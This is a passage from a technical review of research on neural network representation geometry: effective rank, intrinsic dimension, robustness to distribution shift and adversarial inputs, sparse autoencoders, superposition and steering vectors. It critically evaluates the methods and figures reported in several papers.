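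The checkpoints also share a trend over training. The best one, from epoch 199 (apparently the last), had an accuracy of 89.75% on shifted inputs. Graph complexity selected this checkpoint, but always taking the last one would have done the same. A score combining complexity and curvature selected epoch 160, with 86.25%, and curvature alone selected epoch 60, with 71.25%.

Several of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Selecting by complexity gave epoch 199 in the first test but epoch 20 in a second test, on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images. Selecting by the combined score gave epochs 160 and 60. According to the paper, both tests used the same checkpoints and computed the geometry from ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so the selections should have been identical. Under the usual significance test, the p-values for the seven correlations also imply different numbers of checkpoints, about 20 for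 curvature, 45 for complexity and 130 for CKA.

The reported complexities are also too large to fit the definition. A normalized Laplacian's eigenvalues never exceed 2, so the natural logarithm of their product can't exceed 0.69 times the number of points. One reported complexity is 1,002, but the graphs it describes have at most 300 points, judging by their heat traces, so it should be no more than about 210. The calculation probably used a different matrix from the one in the definition.

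To check whether their measures depend on meaningful structure, Hazratian and Zia shuffled the class labels or the features, which removed or reversed the correlations, and rotated the representations, which largely preserved them. The measures therefore depend on how the images of each class are arranged, but so does ordinary accuracy. The correlations also grew stronger as the corruption became more severe, which they take as a sign that geometry reflects robustness more than it reflects ordinary performance. Comparing geometry with ordinary accuracy as predictors at each level of severity would test this.

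The strongest correlation in the study is hard to interpret because the paper never defines anisotropy. An appendix describes giving all principal components equal variance as a way to reduce it, which suggests that high anisotropy means a few directions hold most of the variance. If so, accuracy on shifted inputs rose as effective rank fell. This would happen in a classifier approaching neural collapse, whose effective rank falls as its accuracy improves. But some researchers use "anisotropy" to mean high average cosine similarity, which can rise without changing the effective rank of the centered representations.

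*Geometric Stability* (2026) controls for performance on clean images. It tests 170 models on each of two datasets, measuring how consistent a representation's geometry is across different subsets of its features. It compares this consistency with the drop in LogME, a score for how well a linear model on the features fits the labels, under 19 kinds of severe corruption. With the clean score held fixed, the two had a small association on CIFAR-10 that didn't replicate on CIFAR-100. Consistency is neither rank nor dimension, but the same control would suit tests of both.

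### Late layers that lose rank

Low rank may go with better accuracy during one training run, but the relationship seems to reverse across the layers of a single network. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained classifiers on small images and attached a linear probe to every layer. In a 19-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, probes reached 95% of the network's final accuracy by layer 7. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, added little accuracy but reduced the numerical rank to about the number of classes. They define numerical rank as the number of covariance eigenvalues larger than a thousandth of the largest.

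They then trained new probes to classify images from ten CIFAR-100 classes. In most experiments, these probes were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel, and their accuracy fell along with rank inside it. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels and transferred worse.

This is a test of transfer to new classes, because each probe trains on labelled examples of them, though Masarczyk and colleagues call it out-of-distribution generalization. Chou and colleagues' finding that higher dimension within classes goes with better results on CIFAR-100 also comes from a transfer test. A network could transfer poorly to new classes and still recognise its original classes in foggy images.

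Rank may also fall alongside accuracy from layer to layer without causing the decline, because many properties change steadily with depth. Comparisons between checkpoints have a similar weakness. Timing helps to distinguish the tunnel from ordinary neural collapse, which appears late in training. In the VGG, the rank of the deeper layers fell close to the number of classes within the first 75 training steps.

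Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how general the tunnel is with 64 networks and 8,604 probes. They divided probe accuracy at the last hidden layer by probe accuracy at the best layer, so a network that reaches 45% at the last layer and 60% at the best retains 75% of its performance. Averaged over eight new datasets, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80%, and only four retained at least 95%.

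The number of training classes had the largest effect on the share retained. Adding random crops and flips to the training data raised the average share from 64% to 78%. In two VGG networks that differed only in image resolution, accuracy on new datasets began to fall at layer 9 with images 32 pixels wide and at layer 13 with images 224 pixels wide. Among the widely used ImageNet networks that Harun and colleagues tested, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel.

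Rank could explain why the number of classes matters, because collapsed classes can span more directions when there are more of them. Harun and colleagues didn't test this explanation, since they related the tunnel to training and architecture settings, not to rank. Their analysis does suggest that results from small datasets such as CIFAR-10 exaggerate how much the late layers of larger, more broadly trained networks lose.

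### Rank measured on shifted eye photographs

The measurements so far describe a network's geometry on familiar images. In *SEEC*, Nahass, Fleishaker and colleagues (2026) also measured it on shifted images. They trained encoders on photographs of single eyes, cropped from public collections of faces. They computed the participation ratio of the projector's 128 outputs on new crops from the same sources, on a high-resolution set and on 35,082 clinic photographs. They compared three self-supervised methods: VICReg; InfoNCE, which pushes different images apart; and LeJEPA, which explicitly encourages embeddings to spread evenly.

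LeJEPA had the highest participation ratio on every set. The table gives its best values as a share of the 128 outputs.

| Encoder | Same sources | High-resolution set | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

For ViT-B, a vision transformer, this is a fall from about 93 directions to 15. Every training method lost rank under shift.

The researchers also trained probes to locate nine landmarks, such as the corners of the eye, on photographs of celebrities. They tested the same probes on a different collection of faces. These are the average errors, in pixels, for encoders that started from random weights:

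| Training method | ResNet-101 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 10.33 | 4.24 |
| LeJEPA | 5.16 | 4.42 |
| VICReg | 4.94 | 4.60 |

LeJEPA had the highest rank but never the lowest average error. The transformers lost much more rank under shift than the ResNets, yet they located the landmarks more accurately. On disease classification with frozen transformers, LeJEPA's accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.91 for InfoNCE and 0.90 for VICReg. The test set had roughly 127 images, so a difference of 0.03 is about four images.

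The study gives no reason to prefer a high-rank encoder, but it isn't a clean test of whether losing rank lowers performance. Nahass and colleagues measured rank on the projector's outputs but performance on the encoder's outputs. Rank fell most on the clinic photographs, which have no labels, so accuracy couldn't be measured there. That fall may also be partly due to the photographs themselves. If they vary in fewer of the ways that an encoder captures, its outputs will occupy fewer directions even if it handles each photograph well.

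### When a smaller gap means lower accuracy

Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, argue that lower rank makes models more robust. They prove that, under several assumptions, features with a higher stable rank have a larger gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy. The idea is that when variance is spread into weaker directions, a shift can affect the predictions in more ways.

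They tested this by keeping only the leading $r$ singular directions of the features of 22 language models. With $r = 64$, the gap narrowed by 24% and the models kept 87.5% of their ordinary accuracy. The gap generally widened as $r$ increased, with a correlation of 0.395.

But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better performance under shift, since a model that guesses at random has no gap. Suppose a model has 80% ordinary accuracy and 60% shifted accuracy. If truncation keeps 87.5% of the ordinary accuracy and narrows the gap by 24%, ordinary accuracy falls to 70% and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15.2, so shifted accuracy falls to 54.8%. At these average rates, truncation improves shifted accuracy only for models that originally lose more than 52% of their accuracy under shift.

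Most of the study concerns weights rather than activations. Bae and colleagues computed statistics from the weight matrices of 116 models of text, images, proteins and other data, and correlated them with the drop in performance under shift. The best single statistic across all the models had a correlation of only 0.245. They then divided the models into 15 groups by architecture and training method and chose the best statistic for each group, which raised the average absolute correlation to 0.824. The direction of the correlation varied between groups. For example, a higher average stable rank was associated with a larger drop in BERT-style text models (0.81) but a smaller drop in protein models (−0.89).

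Choosing a statistic separately for each group inflates the average. The groups contain 5 to 16 models, and with only five models, a random ordering has an absolute rank correlation of at least 0.8 13% of the time. If the seven statistics the study ended up using were independent, at least one would reach that level 63% of the time. They overlap, so the true figure is lower. The number of parameters, with no selection, averaged 0.686 and matched or beat the chosen statistic in six groups.

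Bae and colleagues also recorded predictions for three other model families before testing them, and got the direction right each time. In the most informative test, the correlation was 0.82 across 11 models of brain recordings. For the other two families, they correctly predicted that the larger of two models would be more robust, but a rule based on size could also have predicted this. In another experiment, they modified weight matrices to narrow the gap, and the stable rank of the features rose in both cases where they measured it, which is the opposite of what their explanation requires.

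### Adversarial inputs and the images a network accepts

Ordinary accuracy is a poor baseline for adversarial robustness. One standard CIFAR-10 network has 94.8% ordinary accuracy but classifies no test images correctly when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) relate this weakness to the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class $c$:

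$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has $D = 3{,}072$ numbers, one for each color of each pixel. The set consists of images, so its dimension describes input space, not the network's activations, and the two dimensions can be very different. For example, if a network reduces each image to one weighted sum of its pixels, its representations are one-dimensional, but the images whose sum exceeds a threshold can still fill half of the 3,072-dimensional space. The study therefore gives no direct evidence on whether a representation with low effective rank is more robust.

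Salvatore and colleagues sample the set by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the probability of class $c$ until it passes 0.9. They then apply the participation ratio and TwoNN to the resulting images.

| Images of one class | Participation ratio | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images accepted by the standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
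| Images accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

Across 18 networks, those with lower dimensions had higher accuracy under adversarial attack. ImageNet models with at least 70% ordinary accuracy followed the same trend. A standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000, out of a possible 150,528. Most of the sampled images look like noise to people. But for one network with 71% accuracy under attack, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and their participation ratios were only 80 to 140.

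Salvatore and colleagues explain the trend with a simple model, in which the accepted images form a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random center. For a random image, each coordinate of the difference from that center has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The ellipsoid doesn't extend in $D-d$ of the directions, so these contribute $(D-d)/6$ to the expected squared distance. In the other $d$ directions, the image is about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the center, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's effective radius $R$ counts:

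$$\text{expected squared distance} \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big)^2$$

In a simulation with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. An attacker should therefore need a smaller perturbation to reach a higher-dimensional ellipsoid.

The conclusion depends on the ellipsoid's size as well as its dimension. Even a full-dimensional ball would be at a squared distance of about 468 if its radius were 1. The simulated distances are also too large to explain real attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves an image by a squared distance of 3.0, far less than 50.

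In real networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the squared distance from random noise to the accepted images was about 600 for the networks with the lowest dimensions and approached zero for those with the highest. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter and closely followed the same pattern.

**The sampling method could produce much of the relationship between dimension and robustness.** Random noise has a participation ratio near 3,072. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples are still almost pure noise and keep nearly that value. A robust network requires larger changes, which can make the samples more alike and so lower the ratio. Dimension and distance then both partly measure how far the images must move before the network becomes confident. The fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 adds to the problem. Robust networks are typically only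 60–70% confident in their correct answers, while standard ones are often at least 95% confident, so the threshold requires robust networks to be much more confident than usual.

The strict dimension of the accepted set can't explain the differences between networks either. If a network's output changes continuously and it accepts an image with more than 90% confidence, it also accepts all sufficiently similar images. The set therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions for every such network, robust or not. The estimates describe how widely the samples spread in different directions. The comparison with people has a related problem. The participation ratio of 10 describes a collection of photographs, but people would also recognise many other images as belonging to the class, such as a photograph of a cat with slight noise in every pixel.

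In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed using local intrinsic dimension to detect individual adversarial inputs, on the view that attacks push an image off the low-dimensional set of natural data. The following year, Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples that lie on that set, so leaving the set can't fully explain adversarial examples.

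## Are linear or low-dimensional representations easier to interpret?

Linear representations should be easier to interpret with existing tools, because linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all suit concepts that correspond to directions. Lee and colleagues list more than 30 papers that rely on the linear representation hypothesis to justify such methods.

The case for low dimension is that it leaves fewer things to name. But this holds only if each direction carries one concept.

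### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers start by recording a layer's activations on a large amount of text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used 5 million tokens. In the small GPT-2 model, each token gives a vector $x$ of 768 numbers. An encoder turns this vector into a longer list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

In Delisle and Tan's setup, the new list has 3,072 entries, four times as many as $x$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. A "TopK" autoencoder, for example, keeps only the $k$ largest entries, here 64. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

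$$\hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_j$ is that feature's strength on this token. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the squared error $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$ small. Some versions push most of the $f_j$ to zero by penalizing their sum instead of fixing the number of active features.

The autoencoder learns its features without labels. After training, people or a language model read the texts on which a feature is strongest and describe what those texts have in common. Researchers can then strengthen the feature and check whether the model's output changes to match the description. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model write about the bridge.

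### Lines, circles and spirals

Lee and colleagues collect examples of concepts that language models do and don't represent linearly.

| Concept | Models | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 small, Pythia | Straight direction |
| Latitude and longitude of places, release dates of books | Llama 2, Pythia | Straight directions |
| Days of the week, months of the year | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B | Circle |
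| Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B | Spiral |
| Elements of the periodic table | Llama-3-70B | Spiral |
| Countries and their capitals | GPT-J, OLMo-7B | Linear relation |
| Companies and their chief executives | GPT-J, OLMo-7B | No linear relation found |

The last two rows come from *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo and colleagues, 2025). For each relation, they looked for one linear map that turns the representation of any subject, such as France, into that of its object, Paris. Such maps tended to exist when the subjects and objects often appeared together in the training data. Earlier work had found that models learn both relations in the table well, so a missing linear map doesn't mean the model lacks the knowledge. Lee and colleagues point out that the link with frequency may not be causal. If it is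 causal, linear tools will work best on common facts and miss many rarer ones.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles for days and months. Suppose Monday is at angle 0 on a circle of radius 1 and each later day is a seventh of a turn further on, so that day $k$ has the coordinates

$$\big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\big), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 6$$

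One number, the angle, locates a point on the circle, but the variance is split equally between two directions, so the effective rank is 2. Neither coordinate can be interpreted as "day". Tuesday and Sunday, for example, have the same first coordinate. The best linear function of both coordinates explains only 66% of the variance in the day's number, because Sunday is next to Monday on the circle but six days away in the numbering. No single steering vector moves every day one day later, because the step from Thursday to Friday points almost opposite to the step from Monday to Tuesday (cosine −0.90).

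But a linear probe for any particular day would be perfectly accurate, because a straight line can separate each of the seven points from the other six. Here too, a probe's success is weak evidence about the form of the representation.

Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be split, but the two coordinates of a circle can't, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Engels and colleagues present evidence from interventions that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They also note that a circle is still linear in a weaker sense, since it lies in a plane.

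A sparse autoencoder tends to break up such a circle into many directions and use the nearest one for each point. A few directions that span the plane could describe every point, but several would have to be active at once, which training for sparsity discourages. Engels and colleagues used this pattern to find the circles, by grouping autoencoder features with similar directions. Someone who read the features one at a time would see separate features for the days and could miss the order that connects them.

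Researchers disagree about whether the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues reported that mentioning an early or late time of day moves a day's representation towards its neighbour. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with prompts that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. The times shifted the representations in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation due to clock time lay outside the plane of the circle.

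Gupta and colleagues also moved the representation around the circle at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days, which suggests seven separate states. The output changed more smoothly when they did this near the last layer. If the states are separate, the set of day representations has an intrinsic dimension of zero instead of one, and researchers added the curve that connects them. The curve's shape can't show whether the states are separate, so a smooth curve through average representations is weak evidence that a model represents a continuous quantity.

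### More concepts than dimensions

A space with $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly so. The probability that two random directions have a cosine above $\epsilon$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-d\epsilon^2/2}$. Summing over all pairs shows that at least $e^{d\epsilon^2/4}$ directions can have pairwise cosines of at most $\epsilon$. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, this bound gives about 28,000 directions for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and more than $10^{17}$ for $\epsilon = 0.2$.

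In superposition, a network represents more concepts than the representation has dimensions, which causes interference between concepts. For example, a network might represent three concepts in a plane by unit vectors 120 degrees apart. When only the second concept is active, with strength 1, a readout along the first concept's direction gives −0.5 instead of 0. Setting negative readings to zero corrects this error as long as only one concept is active at a time.

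Correcting for interference between concepts that share dimensions requires a nonlinear step. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which two concepts share a single dimension. When both are rarely active, a decoder that zeroes negative values can recover nearly all the variance of each, but the best linear decoder recovers only half.

**Effective rank therefore doesn't count concepts.** If the three concepts in the plane vary independently and equally, the variance is the same in every direction, and the effective rank is 2. A network could represent a hundred concepts in that plane without raising the effective rank. Effective rank can also be much higher than the number of concepts, since a curve with one degree of freedom can have an effective rank of 100.

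Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, instead measure the fraction of a dimension that each concept uses. For a concept with direction $w_i$, this capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2}$$

Each concept in the plane has a capacity of $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = 2/3$, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. In their toy model, the most important concepts each get their own dimension, less important ones share dimensions, and the network does not represent the rest. But computing capacity requires knowing the concept directions, which an interpreter is trying to find.

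### What gives a text a high intrinsic dimension

Sparse autoencoders can also help explain a text's intrinsic dimension. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026) treated the token vectors of each text as a cloud of points and estimated the cloud's intrinsic dimension with a relative of the spanning-tree method. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the average dimension was 7.5 to 8 for scientific and technical writing, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedia articles, and 9 to 10.5 for essays, forum posts and fiction.

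They then correlated these estimates with the features of an autoencoder trained on the same model. The features most associated with low dimension (correlations down to −0.43) were active on formal, structured prose, and those most associated with high dimension (correlations up to 0.40) were active on personal, informal and narrative writing. Strengthening the low-dimension features made the model's text more academic, while strengthening the high-dimension features made it more like a story.

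Pedashenko and colleagues describe these effects as causal, but their check on dimension itself gave mixed results. They had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite 40 human texts to match the description of each feature. Rewriting for the high-dimension features raised the dimension estimates, as expected, but rewriting for the low-dimension features raised some, lowered others and left the rest unchanged.

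The study uses interpretable features to explain the dimension of a text. It doesn't test whether lower-dimensional representations are easier to interpret. The lowest dimension estimates came from broken, repetitive output, so a low value can simply mean that a text contains little variety.

### Predicting how well an autoencoder reconstructs

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, provide the largest direct test. They analyzed 844 public sparse autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they estimated how fast the reconstruction error falls as the number of features $n$ grows, using the approximation

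$$\text{error} \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

An earlier study of GPT-4 found an $\alpha$ of 0.181 at one layer, which means that doubling the number of features removes about 12% of the error. In Gemma, $\alpha$ varied from layer to layer and was generally lower where the representations had a higher intrinsic dimension and more curvature. Curvature here is how much the share of variance outside a flat approximation increases as the neighbourhood around a point grows.

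Across the 42 layers of the larger model, intrinsic dimension alone explained 81% of the variation in $\alpha$, and curvature alone explained 93%. Depth is a confounder, because geometry and $\alpha$ both change from layer to layer, so the team left out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their $\alpha$ from the remaining ones. Dimension and curvature together explained 83% of the variation in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one, better than any formula based on depth.

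Intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together in Gemma, so the team also built 150 artificial datasets in which they varied independently. Among datasets with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained at the largest size, and intrinsic dimension explained 23%.

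The autoencoders reconstructed the flat datasets almost perfectly, as one would expect, because a flat set with at most 16 dimensions needs no more than 16 active features and the autoencoders could use 32. So in this experiment, a higher dimension was a problem only when the data were curved. The results for real models come from one model family, and most layers had autoencoders of only two sizes. Still, the results are good evidence that geometry affects how efficiently a sum of a few directions can describe a representation.

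### When low rank makes features unreliable

An autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without learning useful features. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on ten language models several times each, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the direction of a feature from another run. A feature that appears in only one run is a poor candidate for something the model itself uses.

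In many of these models, a few huge activations put nearly all the variance on the first principal component. Its share ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The stable rank is the reciprocal of this share, so it ranged from 1.43 down to about 1.00. The larger the share, the fewer of the 50 most important features reappeared in other runs (correlation −0.93), so features were less reliable in models with lower stable rank. In Gemma-2-9B, 92% of these features reappeared, compared with 6% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

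Each autoencoder run finds a different set of features because many combinations can rebuild the dominant direction $v$. An autoencoder can use $v$ itself, or it can add features pointing along $v + a$ and $v - a$, for any $a$, since the $a$ terms cancel. Removing one feature from such a set breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, which makes the feature look important.

The problem also distorts the usual measure of reconstruction quality. The Qwen autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

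Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant component before training and added it back afterwards. This test matters because comparing models would be thin evidence alone, with only ten models from five families and the two lowest shares both from Gemmas. In the affected models, removing the component raised the proportion of top features that were shared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Autoencoders that penalized the sum of the feature strengths avoided the problem without this step, and 95% to 100% of their top features were shared in all eight models tested. Low rank therefore predicts a fault in some kinds of autoencoder, which a different training method can fix, rather than a model that is inherently hard to interpret.

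### Ratings of clarity

**No study appears to have tested whether effective rank, intrinsic dimension or linearity predicts how clear people or language models find a network's features.** The nearest evidence is in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024), which used Claude 3 Opus to explain 100 random autoencoder features and 100 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet, and then to predict their activations from the explanations. The features scored significantly higher on average. This suggests that directions found by an autoencoder are easier to describe than single neurons. But both came from the same model, so the comparison can't show whether features are clearer in models or layers with different geometry.

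Reconstruction accuracy is a poor substitute for such ratings. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) reports that autoencoders that reconstruct accurately with few features often mix several concepts in one feature. In its simplified model, requiring one concept per feature always makes reconstruction worse or increases the number of active features. We therefore can't draw conclusions about clarity from Zaher and colleagues' results.

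*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that average interpretability scores were stable, but individual features that ranked highly on one set of texts often didn't on a paraphrase of it. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. For vision models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the evidence on clarity as inconclusive and the choice of measure as unsettled. A correlation between geometry and these scores would be hard to interpret until the scores can reliably separate trained features from random ones.

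### Predicting whether steering works

For steering, there is direct evidence. The usual steering vector $\mu$ is the average difference between representations of examples with and without a behaviour. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, built such vectors for 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, in six models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They measured steerability as the change in the model's preference for the desired answer for each unit of the vector added. They compared this with several properties of the training examples, including the signal-to-noise ratio

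$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\mathrm{trace}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{trace}(\Sigma^-)}$$

where $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariances of the two groups. This is the reciprocal of twice the class-distance normalized variance that Galanti and colleagues used to study transfer to new classes. Agreement is the average cosine between $\mu$ and the individual differences, so it measures linearity in the directional sense. Intrinsic dimension is the TwoNN estimate for the differences. The table gives Pearson correlations with steerability.

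| Property | Range over six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Intrinsic dimension was a weak predictor of how well steering worked. Higher dimension was associated with better steering on the truthfulness and safety datasets but worse steering on the personality datasets.

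The comparison favors the signal-to-noise ratio, because a longer $\mu$ raises the ratio and also affects the model more for each unit added. Agreement doesn't depend on length and did almost as well, so length can't explain the whole result. All the tests used multiple-choice answers, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to free text.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, tested steering on free text, with a language model as the judge. For each concept, they computed 500 difference vectors from 5 pairs of prompts and 100 questions. Steering was more likely to work well at layers where these vectors pointed in similar directions. Searching only the 15 layers where the vectors agreed most cut the number of trials needed to get close to the best result by 39.8% on average across three model families.

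They also measured how much a concept's direction changed from question to question. Concepts whose direction changed more took longer to tune (a correlation of 0.44) and had weaker best results (−0.46). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that steering is reliable when the differences agree in direction and the two groups of examples are well separated.

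These studies support the narrow claim that a concept is easier to steer when it has nearly the same direction in different contexts. However, a correlation of −0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in Robertson and colleagues' best results. A poor result may also reflect a bad choice of layer or steering strength, so they searched over both before judging a concept hard to steer.
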